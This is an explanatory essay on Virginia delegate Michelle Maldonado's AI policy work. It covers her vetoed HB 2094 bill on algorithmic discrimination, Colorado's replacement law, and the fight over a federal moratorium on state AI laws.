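# Michelle Maldonado's views on responsible AI and the role of the states

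## Who is Michelle Maldonado?

Michelle Lopes Maldonado is an American technology lawyer and former Democratic legislator who works on AI policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, DC. From January 2022 to May 2026 she served in Virginia's House of Delegates, the lower chamber of the General Assembly. Her best-known work there is HB 2094, a bill that would have made companies check for discrimination before letting AI systems decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Both chambers passed it in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it the following month.

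The bill drew attention well outside Virginia. Congress had passed no general law on AI. Virginia would have been the second state, after Colorado, to enact a statute of this kind, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia*.

### From AOL to the House of Delegates

Maldonado earned a law degree at George Washington University and practised technology, corporate and government contracts law at two large firms, Reed Smith and Dentons, according to ITIF's *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*. She then spent seven years at the internet company AOL, where she moved from legal work to the business side and held the posts of senior counsel and business development director. In her Southern Regional Education Board profile, *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*, she says her work there covered platform technology, online privacy and e-commerce. She had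 this experience before she voted on any technology bill. After AOL, she spent ten years in online education and founded Lucenscia, a small leadership training and business strategy firm.

Maldonado filed to run for the Virginia House of Delegates in 2021, two weeks before the deadline, according to Governing's 2023 profile *A Bipartisan Effort to Get Ahead of Fast-Moving Technology*. The Democratic incumbent, Lee Carter, was running for governor at the same time. She beat Carter and one other candidate in the House primary with 44% of the vote, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Lee Jin Carter* page. She then won the general election by 54.7% to 45.1%, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *2021 House of Delegates* page. She represented the 50th district and, from 2024, the 20th, around the cities of Manassas and Manassas Park, some 30 miles west of Washington.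 In 2024 she also ran for Congress and got 3.2% in a crowded Democratic primary, as Kraft reports in *Virginia Del. Michelle Maldonado to resign May 31*.

### The Technology and Innovation Caucus

In Maldonado's first year, a bill on facial recognition divided the House. She told Governing that misinformation about the technology and fear of what it could do had made it clear to her that too few delegates understood it. She did not blame them, since most legislators are generalists. In response, she founded a Technology and Innovation Caucus, with herself as chair and a Republican, Karen Greenhalgh, as vice chair.

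The caucus had about a dozen members, but it opened nearly all its meetings to everyone and streamed them live. One session on facial recognition drew 40 or 50 people, while Maldonado estimated that a caucus meeting might usually get four. When the House was debating automatic licence plate readers, she found people for and against them and had each side explain its view in technical terms. Greenhalgh described this practice as sharing "information rather than positions."

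Maldonado did not think legislators could stop at that rule for the caucus. In February 2023 the members met with the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that works on police accountability. Near the end of the meeting, one delegate objected strongly to technologies that police already had. "I think the horse has left the barn," Maldonado replied. She argued that it no longer mattered whether anyone liked the technology, and that legislators needed a position on how to put it in place while protecting citizens and businesses. This is a pragmatic starting point, but it rules out rejecting the technology and leaves only the conditions of its use to debate. She went on to write laws of that kind.

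That summer she set up another group on AI, which included caucus members, educators, police and representatives of Apple and Amazon. Its first subject was the government's use of AI in making decisions, and Maldonado wanted findings in time for the 2024 session.

She also sat on Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which studies possible AI rules and recommends them to the legislature, and on its AI subcommittee. She was vice chair of the AI, cybersecurity and privacy task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves lawmakers and their staff in every state. She joined the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, in which more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states shared information about AI bills. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that gets most of its money from the private sector, convened the group until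 February 2025. It withdrew after opponents of state AI laws accused it of partisanship, which it denied. Her colleagues on the steering committee included Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas.

### What HB 2094 required

Maldonado filed HB 2094 in January 2025. The Joint Commission backed the effort, and Senator Lashrecse Aird sponsored Senate legislation on the same subject, according to Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025). Almost everything in the final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), depends on a few definitions.

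*Algorithmic discrimination* meant the use of an AI system that unlawfully treated people unfavourably or affected them unequally because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age, disability or limited English. The definition did not cover a company testing its own system for bias or widening a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

A *consequential decision* was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's marital status, release from prison, or access to employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care or legal services.

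HB 2094 defined a *developer* as a company that builds or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system and makes it available in Virginia. A *deployer* was a company that uses such a system there to make consequential decisions. Government bodies apparently counted as neither, because the bill's definition of a "person" left them out. So a parole board could have relied on a risk score without having any obligations under the bill, even though parole is first on its list of consequential decisions.

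The bill's hardest definition is of a *high-risk AI system*. The system had to be "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. It was a substantial factor only if the deployer used its output as the "principal basis" for the decision, which meant using the output without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". Under Colorado's law, WilmerHale explained, it was enough that the system assisted in making the decision.

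The "or" before "meaningful consideration" makes it unclear whether the law would cover a system if an employee clicked "approve" on every recommendation without reading any. The system could fall outside the law because a human took part, or be covered because nobody gave its output meaningful consideration. The bill never took effect, so no court resolved the ambiguity.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give their customers documents describing the system's purpose and limits, how they had tested it and what they had done about the risk of bias. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and notify the people they were judging. They also had to complete an *impact assessment*, a documented check of the system's purpose, data, outputs, performance and discrimination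 risks, before first using the system and again before using a significant update.

Companies could have met much of this by following an existing standard. The bill named the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A system that conformed to either, or to another recognised framework, would have been presumed to meet the related requirements. A company that complied with its section of the act would also have been presumed to have used reasonable care, unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption.

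Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so individuals could not sue under it. The penalty was up to $1,000 for each violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if it was wilful, plus legal costs. A company had a defence if it found its own violation, fixed it within 45 days, told the attorney general and otherwise complied with the act. The attorney general could also give a company 45 days to fix a violation before going to court. Many banks, insurers and health care providers were fully or partly exempt, mostly because other regulators already supervised them.

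### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool to a retail chain in Virginia. The tool scores and ranks 450 applications. The chain interviews the top 50 applicants and automatically rejects the other 400 without a recruiter opening their applications.

The software company is the developer and the chain is the deployer. A decision about access to employment counts as a consequential decision, and the ranking is the principal basis for the 400 rejections. The tool is therefore probably a high-risk AI system, though the software company could dispute that. If the company had marketed the tool only as an aid to recruiters, it could argue that nobody "specifically intended" the tool to decide anything, or that ranking is a "preparatory task", which the bill exempted. If a recruiter had read all 450 applications with the scores alongside, the bill most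 likely would not have covered the tool.

It is also unclear whether the act covered job applicants. It protected "consumers", a term it defined to exclude people acting in an "employment context". WilmerHale read this as a carve-out for employers that use AI. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins read it to mean that people looking for a job are acting for personal reasons, so they are still consumers and enter an employment context only after being hired. The second reading seems better, since otherwise the words "access to employment" in the list of consequential decisions would have almost no effect. On that reading, the law might well not have covered monitoring of existing staff.

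If the act did apply, the software company would have had to give the chain its documentation before the sale, including the information needed for an impact assessment. The chain would have had to complete that assessment and set up its risk programme before ranking anyone, then keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the tool. No later than the tool's first interaction with an applicant, the chain would have had to disclose in plain language what the tool measured, how, and why that was relevant to the job. If the chain had altered the tool enough to create a new risk of discrimination, it would also have taken on the developer's documentation duties.

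The 400 rejected applicants' rights depended on what data the tool had used. If it had used only what they wrote in their applications, the chain had to give them a prompt decision but didn't have to explain it. If the tool had also used personal data from elsewhere, such as a purchased background file, the chain had to give its main reasons, name the type and source of the data, let them correct errors, and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

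Finally, suppose the chain never told any of the 400 about the tool. Ogletree Deakins warned that penalties could add up quickly because each violation counts separately. If a court treated each missing notice as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, or $4 million if the chain had acted wilfully. If the chain were given 45 days to fix the problem and did so, it might pay nothing.

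### The votes, the veto and the move to ITIF

The votes were close throughout. VPAP's *HB2094* (2025) lists two House committee votes of 12 to 10, then passage by the full House, 51 to 47, on 4 February. The Senate passed its own version 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted it 52 to 46 the next day. Maldonado had told a Senate committee that she had worked on the bill with dozens of interested groups for more than a year, and that each had won something and given something up (quoted in Andrews, *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*).

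Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, mainly because he thought it would burden small firms and slow the industry's growth. The House sustained the veto on 2 April. Maldonado's side had no realistic chance of overriding it. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Democrats held 51 of 100 seats in the House and 21 of 40 in the Senate, according to Schmidt (2025) in *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown*.

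Democrats won the governorship that November, but Maldonado planned a narrower bill than HB 2094. In an interview for Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, she said she would bring back parts of it for the health sector only, alongside about a dozen other technology bills. In her last session, the legislature dropped most AI bills or postponed them until 2027, including her bill on children's use of chatbots, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Many sponsors blamed a presidential order that threatened broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

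Maldonado resigned effective 31 May 2026, about a year and a half before the end of her third term. She told the news site Dogwood that her family needed her and that legislators' low pay had made it hard to stay (*Virginia delegate resigning for tech policy job; special election coming*). Sonia Vásquez Luna won the special election for the seat and took the oath on 6 November, according to Potomac Local News' *Sonia Vásquez Luna sworn in as House District 20 delegate* (2026).

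ITIF announced Maldonado's appointment as associate director of AI policy in its Center for Data Innovation after she left the House. She said on joining that policymakers would need frameworks that "both address legitimate risks and support continued innovation".

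## What should companies have to do before AI makes decisions about people?

Maldonado thinks companies should check an AI system for discriminatory results before they release it, and again if they change it significantly. She gave her reasons most fully in a Pluribus News *Q&A* from around the start of the 2025 session, when HB 2094 was new.

### The case for checking first

She began by saying that hiring tools had already dropped women and people of colour from the lists they gave to human resources staff, and that algorithms had caused unintended effects in housing lotteries. She named no company or study. Her argument holds even if such harms happen only sometimes, but whether a statewide duty is worth its cost depends a good deal on how often they happen.

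Second, she said that technology companies already test whether a product runs properly and gives the right output as part of quality assurance. She wanted them to also test whether the algorithm marginalises people or affects some groups worse than others.

If a group was missing from the output, she said, the company would need to find out why and decide whether the reason made sense. A skewed result would not prove wrongdoing. Suppose half of the 450 job applicants ranked by the retail chain's tool are women, but only five women are in the top 50. The software company finds that the tool marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. That has little to do with working in a shop, so the company removes the factor. If the job were driving a lorry, and the tool favoured people with the required licence, most of them men, the company might keep the factor and record its reasons.

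The comparison with quality assurance is limited because ordinary testing checks a product against its specification, and a hiring tool can meet its specification and still be unfair. It might accurately predict whom the chain's managers would have hired, and so reproduce their prejudices. Maldonado's approach lets a company start investigating before it has settled what fairness requires, but the company has to settle that before it can decide what to do.

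The final bill also differed from her description of it. "We are focusing first on developers," she told Pluribus News, yet the final text gave the impact assessment to deployers. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists two obligations for developers and three for deployers. The Washington think tank worried that schools, police stations and small companies would have to follow technical standards. It was probably mistaken about schools and police stations, since the bill apparently left out government bodies, but the worry about small companies is still valid. Deployers know more about the job and the applicants, but asking a shop to assess a tool it bought is different from asking the manufacturer to test it before release.

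Her last argument was that legislators had waited to act on social media, and everyone had seen how hard it was to correct course afterwards. This is a good reason to act early when a product spreads fast and its harms are hard to undo. But many of the harms that people blame on social media had no law against them, whereas discrimination in hiring has been illegal for decades. Her critics emphasized existing law.

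### Is existing law enough?

Pluribus News asked Maldonado why it wasn't enough to punish companies under existing discrimination law. "I think it's both-and," she replied. She wanted checks at the start as well as penalties.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto the bill. It wanted legislators to rely on existing laws and add rules only where those laws fell short. It complained that the General Assembly had never analysed whether existing laws, such as the Virginia Human Rights Act, already covered these harms. Youngkin agreed, citing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel in *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). They were right that those laws apply to AI. After the veto, Ogletree Deakins warned companies that they could still be liable if an AI tool produced biased hiring decisions.

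However, people can only use a discrimination law if they suspect discrimination. Each of the chain's 400 rejected applicants would see their own rejection, but not how the tool had scored everyone else. Without a duty to tell them, they might not know that a tool had scored them. The chain might not have noticed the pattern either. This seems the best argument for "both-and", and Maldonado made only part of it. Her example was redlining, the practice of refusing loans in neighbourhoods with many Black residents, which she put down to a failure to check. Redlining is a poor example because lenders and officials drew the lines around those neighbourhoods on purpose, and checks are more useful against discrimination that nobody intended.

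Brianna January, director of state and local government relations at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, raised a different problem. She argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who signs off on its decision, as Andrews reported. She concluded that the remedies should be the same online and offline. The coalition's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, made a similar argument in an opinion piece, Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025). He gave two different recommendations, first calling for stronger civil rights laws and then writing "just enforce the laws already on the books".

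The problem January raises is real, but it is harder for a court than for a company testing its own tool. A court has to work out afterwards what the software and the recruiter each contributed, while a company can run the tool on old applications before release, with no recruiter involved, and see what it does. Maldonado doesn't seem to have answered January directly, but the "diagnostic" she described to Pluribus News would do this. Records from these early tests would also help whoever later has to trace blame.

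The U.S. Chamber also feared a patchwork of state laws that small businesses would struggle to follow. Maldonado expected several states to introduce similar bills in 2025, and hoped lawmakers would write model legislation together on other issues. After the session she told Hamid that people in other states were already using her bill as a model (Hamid, in *Michelle Maldonado*). But similar bills still differ on important points, and hers had already narrowed Colorado's definition of a high-risk system.

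### Innovation, small firms and the cost

Maldonado denied that the bill would stifle innovation. She said it did not forbid anyone to use AI and gave companies "a piece to plug into your quality assurance process." Youngkin objected that the bill was a "rigid framework" for a fast-moving industry and would weigh most on small firms without large legal departments. Maldonado's point that the bill did not ban AI does not answer this objection, because complying with the bill could still be expensive.

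The charge that the bill was too rigid is the weaker half of the case against it. Maldonado had said that guardrails should be "breathable and flexible" but firm enough to hold companies to account, and CSIS called the bill's reliance on existing standards business-friendly. Youngkin had also accepted similar conditions for AI used by the state. According to Ogletree Deakins, his Executive Order 30 of 2024 required state agencies' AI systems, including those from outside vendors, to meet standards on transparency and risk.

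The small-firm objection is stronger. Writing a risk policy costs a firm with ten customers nearly as much as it costs a firm with ten thousand. The U.S. Chamber pointed out that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's privacy law, had no explicit relief for small businesses. Maldonado could have exempted the smallest firms, but a tiny company's tool can be used to reject as many people as a large company's.

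After the veto, lawyers repeated an estimate that the bill would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. Ogletree Deakins credited the figure to "industry analysts" without naming them or giving a method. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) stated it as fact within a summary of Youngkin's reasons, so a reader could easily mistake it for the governor's own number, but his veto message contains no cost estimate.

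The "nearly $30 million" figure most likely comes from a February 2025 Chamber of Progress analysis, which CIO Dive and Kovacevich both cited. But that analysis put the cost at $290 million. Someone may have dropped a zero, since a tenth of that is $29 million, though this is a guess. Neither CIO Dive nor Kovacevich explained how the coalition reached its total. Kovacevich valued Virginia's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so $290 million would be about 17% of the sector's value and $29 million less than 2%.

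Another opponent, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy, said that small businesses could each pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, a range too wide to be much help. The R Street Institute's *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* says that no state agency had studied the bill's wider economic impact. A burden on small firms is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it would be, and Maldonado had no figures to show that it would be small.

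### Too many ways out

Consumer groups, by contrast, thought the bill was too weak. Consumer Reports (2025) told senators that loopholes would lead to low compliance. In a letter five days later with the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) asked them for many changes, including an outright ban on discriminatory AI tools, a right for individuals to sue and an end to the presumptions that protected companies. The letter also objected that companies could refuse an appeal if they thought one was not in the consumer's "best interest", and could withhold trade secrets even from the attorney general.

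EPIC's main complaint was that companies could decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them. It said this had already happened under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and has similar definitions (EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025)).

This is the most damaging criticism of HB 2094, because the bill fails Maldonado's own test of holding companies to account. The retail chain could probably have escaped the bill by having a recruiter consider each application alongside its score, and the scores would have been just as biased. The industry's complaint could also be true. Careless companies would avoid paying for the assessment by deciding that their tools only assisted a human, so the law would cost the most to careful companies, which need it least.

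Maldonado knew that the compromise pleased few people. "Nobody is 100% happy with this bill," she told Pluribus News, and she said much the same to the Senate committee. Andrews reported that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the committee they now supported the amended version. Complaints from both sides don't show that a bill has found the right balance, because it can be both too costly to comply with and too easy to avoid.

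Andrews (2025) pointed out in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that Youngkin could have sent the bill back with amendments. Maldonado had signalled that she would keep discussing improvements if he signed it. The week before the veto, she told the public radio programme 1A that "we will try again", and gave social media as her reason once more. After the veto, she said she was disappointed and that the bill would have ensured nobody could use AI to discriminate in housing, health care, education and other areas (*Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push*, Pluribus News, 2025).

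That was an overstatement. The bill required reasonable care, and a company can take reasonable care and still end up discriminating. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC said it was "pleased" by the veto.

### Lawsuits and auditors

Some groups, including the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Maldonado told Pluribus News that AI was "too new" for this. That is a weak reason. Youngkin also cited the speed of change as an argument against her bill. If anything, novelty seems a better argument against detailed rules than against liability, since a court can judge each case on its facts.

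She could have argued that courts need to know what careful testing looks like, and that required checks would show them. David Walton, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, made a similar point in the article on the firm's November 2025 interview with her. He expected assessments to help employers show juries that they had acted reasonably.

In that interview she was also cautious about letting individuals sue. Democrats had just won full control of the state government, and she recalled that they last lost it after passing a lot of legislation quickly. This reason is political and doesn't address whether private lawsuits would work. She saw a possible exception for companion chatbots and minors, and expected more debate about whether the attorney general should be the only enforcer.

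R Street cited a state estimate that the attorney general would need at least two more lawyers and an investigator to enforce HB 2094, at $425,475 a year. R Street meant this as a warning about bureaucracy, but it also helps EPIC's case for private lawsuits, because three people can't investigate many companies.

Maldonado had worked with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on audit provisions that seemed too onerous. She told Fisher Phillips that industry lacked people with the skills to audit AI systems, and that government and business would have to build an "independent capacity" together. The shortage complicates her quality-assurance argument. Under HB 2094 a deployer could assess its own system, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to accept a convenient explanation for a skewed result. Outside auditors would help, but companies would struggle to find them if a law required them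 now, and without such a law few people have a reason to train as auditors.

She also criticised the industry's habit of building fast, breaking things and trying again. She still wanted companies to build quickly and compete, but also to protect people as they did so and accept that "just because" they can do something doesn't mean they should. Releasing a product early and fixing it later works well enough when a bug crashes a program, but the fix doesn't help an applicant whom the first version wrongly rejected.

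### Colorado's law, rewritten before it began

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024 but complained of a "complex compliance regime". Kovacevich cited Polis's doubts when he urged Youngkin to use his veto.

Colorado's law never took effect. The state moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement, which both chambers had passed by overwhelming majorities (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). Because no company had to complete an impact assessment under the original law, it offers no evidence on whether assessments catch discrimination or drive companies away.

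It does show that people who had backed such a law lost confidence in it before trying it. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). This counts for more from him than it would from a trade association. But he had no results to judge the law by, and the politics had changed. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the signs of growing concern about overregulation.

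Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which were most of what Maldonado wanted companies to do beforehand. Developers still have to document known risks and limits, and deployers have to tell people about the tool. After an adverse decision, deployers still have to explain it within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

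In other ways the new law is stricter than HB 2094, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It applies if a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. It explicitly protects employees and job applicants. The human reviewer must have the power to change the decision and must not simply defer to the software. The retail chain would probably be covered even if a recruiter had read all 450 applications beside the scores, and the rejected applicants could ask for another review. EPIC had wanted Virginia to close several of these gaps. Colorado also dealt with January's problem by dividing liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, though fault will still have to be proved.

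In October 2026, EPIC and its allies pressed for stronger rules under the lighter law, while the U.S. Chamber asked for at least another year to comply. The Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of the costs (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber had made much the same complaint in Virginia 20 months earlier. The complaint is fair, but the Chamber speaks for more than three million businesses and could also collect some figures itself.

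Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado should then begin to learn whether notices and human review help people, but not whether impact assessments do, because the law doesn't require them.

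## Why should states act when Congress has not?

Maldonado's case for state laws started from the complaint that government moves too slowly to keep up with technology. Governing had described government in 2023 as falling behind while technology sped up. She made the same complaint in June 2024, on a panel called "AI Legislation: States to the Rescue?" with Robert Rodriguez, whose Colorado law was then less than a month old. She said technology moves "at the speed of light" and legislation "at the speed of molasses" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Forward*). To make this an argument for state laws, she also had to show that states were getting something done, since legislators in Richmond can be as slow as those in Washington.

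Late that year IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published an open letter from 62 legislators in 32 states, including Maldonado. They pointed out that Congress had last passed a major data privacy law in 1998, to protect children online. In 2024 alone, 31 states had adopted AI laws or resolutions. Many of these, such as those setting up advisory councils or grant programmes, did little to restrain companies.

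The signers agreed that strong consumer privacy law should be the basis of state AI policy, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or run critical infrastructure. Virginia already had a privacy law. HB 2094, which Maldonado filed soon afterwards, only partly covered the right to know because it had a loophole for decisions with a human involved.

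When Pluribus News asked Maldonado whether she was pursuing state AI legislation because Congress wasn't acting, she said that was exactly why. "We wish we didn't have to," she added, because AI was a national issue and the federal government should have been leading on it. State law was therefore her second choice, and a good federal law would remove much of her reason for it.

### Statutes and executive orders

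Youngkin had already acted on AI without the legislature. Under his Executive Order 30, he set up a task force of ten experts in October 2024 to advise policymakers and state agencies, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). Maldonado thought the task force was helpful but wanted legislation that would lead to requirements "that don't expire depending on who's in office", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). The task force finished its strategy report on 14 January 2026, in Youngkin's last week as governor, according to the Virginia IT Agency's *Commonwealth AI Strategy Report published by AI Task Force* (2026). His successor, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger, did not have to follow it.

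President Trump gave her a better example of how easily executive policy can be undone when he revoked his predecessor's AI policy within days of taking office in January 2025. But statutes don't always last either. Colorado's legislators replaced theirs before it took effect, and Maldonado's bill never became law because Governor Youngkin vetoed it. A stronger reason to prefer statutes is that they can cover private companies. Youngkin's standards for state agencies did not protect someone applying for a job at a retail chain.

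### The ten-year moratorium

On 13 May 2025 a House committee approved a clause in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years (Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025)). The clause covered "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The same day, Maldonado told a reporter that it looked like part of a concerted industry effort to kill the momentum of state AI bills (Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025)).

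She then wrote an open letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues), with seven other state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Hester and Marcus (2025) adapted the letter for the legal website Lawfare as *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, leaving out most of its replies to opponents.

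The group first cited a poll in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. That shows demand for regulation, but it is odd evidence for leaving regulation to the states.

The best argument Gonzalez and colleagues made was that the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer had warned in an earlier Lawfare article that a patchwork of state rules could hold back American companies as competition with China intensified. Gonzalez and colleagues called this a false choice, because there was no lasting federal AI law to take the place of state laws, only executive orders that "come and go with the tides". The moratorium would, for instance, have made twenty states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns unenforceable.

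Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the moratorium as a pause that would let Congress write its own framework. But it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, even if Congress never wrote one.

The letter also contained the exaggerated claim that the clause would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation. The clause was about AI and automated decisions, so a customer's right to make a shop delete their address would probably have survived.

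On China, the group predicted that neither country would win the race, since both were building similar models with similar methods. They said regulation would cost trillion-dollar companies a trivial amount, and that China had caught up despite having more national AI rules than the United States. This reply leaves out small firms, which compliance costs could hurt most. The group also criticised Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the cost of regulation, but gave no estimate of their own. David Walton of Fisher Phillips answered more simply that laws on how employers use AI shouldn't affect its national security side. Requiring a shop to check its hiring tool, for example, does little to slow the training of a frontier model.

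The group based its constitutional argument on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. But the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and companies sell hiring software across state lines. The group expected this objection and predicted "years of lawsuits".

They could have made a narrower argument from *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting. The Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states not to pass laws, and that it overrides state law by regulating private parties. A moratorium without federal rules might have failed that test. But a court could have read the moratorium as giving companies a federal right to be free of state AI rules, much as airlines have a right to be free of state rules on fares.

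Finally, the group warned that if Congress could do this for AI, whichever party held power in Washington could override the states on anything, including abortion and gun control. Many Republicans in state legislatures also opposed the moratorium. On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, including Maldonado, signed a letter asking Congress to drop it. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Advocacy groups organised the letter, and 260 is a small share of the roughly 7,400 state legislators, but the even split makes it hard to dismiss as a Democratic campaign. Forty state attorneys general had already written against the moratorium in May, according to MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.

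At the USA AI Summit in Washington the same day, Maldonado called the moratorium "a dangerous path and also reckless and irresponsible", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). The two Republicans on her panel agreed, according to Whitford's *Congress faces opposition from US state lawmakers to moratorium on AI laws* (2025). Giovanni Capriglione of Texas called it "too big of a hammer". Kirk Cullimore of Utah expected judges to disagree about which laws it covered, even within one state. If he was right, the moratorium would have left companies unsure which state laws still applied, even though it was meant to spare them from following fifty sets of rules.

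At the summit, Maldonado also gave states a larger role than she had in January. She said they would always have one, because some matters would concern them more than they concerned the federal government, and that it was time for "the feds to join us, not to exclude us." This is compatible with wanting Congress to lead, if Congress sets the main rules and states fill the gaps. But it means a federal law wouldn't end her case for state action, and it leaves open which matters should stay with the states.

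Senate Republicans tried a different version, which made the moratorium a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The states had less support than the count suggests, since the 99 included Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium and gave up when a compromise collapsed.

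### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The objection about conflicting state laws, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also raised against HB 2094, is a serious one.

Suppose the retail chain also has shops in Colorado, and recruiters in both states read every application alongside the tool's scores. HB 2094 most likely would not have covered the tool, but Colorado's replacement law probably will. The chain's lawyers would have to work through both definitions to find that out. The chain could then run two hiring processes or use one that satisfies the stricter state. If it used one, Colorado's legislators would in effect be writing the rules for applicants in Virginia, who can't vote them out.

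This is why opponents of state laws appeal to interstate commerce. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy endorsed the moratorium in June 2025 so that Congress could use its power over commerce to set one national policy, according to The Christian Post's *Nonpartisan group calls for moratorium on AI regulation in Virginia*. The cost of following fifty sets of state rules is a good argument for a national law, which Maldonado also wanted, but a much weaker argument for going ten years without such a law.

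Her own remedy was for states to share model bills. The 2024 letter promised drafts by early January, but warned that state laws might still differ and that one member's model bill didn't carry the others' endorsement. Colorado's and Virginia's bills defined algorithmic discrimination in similar words, but the law firm King & Spalding found that they differed in coverage and implementation. Another law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, compared the situation to 2021, when the same two states set competing privacy standards (*Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*). Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* describes further variations in Utah, Texas and California.

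When states work from shared drafts, companies don't have to learn new terms in each state, but they still have to work out whether each law covers them, and that probably accounts for much of their legal cost. A model bill also can't stop a state from rewriting its law later, as Colorado did. States could save companies more by accepting impact assessments that companies have already completed for another state.

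### Smaller bills and a threat to broadband money

By November 2025 Washington was considering a moratorium again. Maldonado told Fisher Phillips that federal threats had forced state lawmakers to change their approach. She would start with disclosure and transparency, alongside the health-only version of HB 2094. She also wanted people to know what data companies collected about them and to be able to stop its use in training language models. Narrower bills give opponents less to attack, but one limited to health care would not protect the retail chain's applicants.

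Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December. The order (Federal Register, 2025) repeats the complaints about fifty regulatory regimes and interstate commerce, and says the country is in a race with adversaries. It also claims that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and told it to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed.

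The lawsuits were a real threat. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April 2026, and that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day. By then Virginia's regular session was over, and legislators there had worried mostly about broadband.

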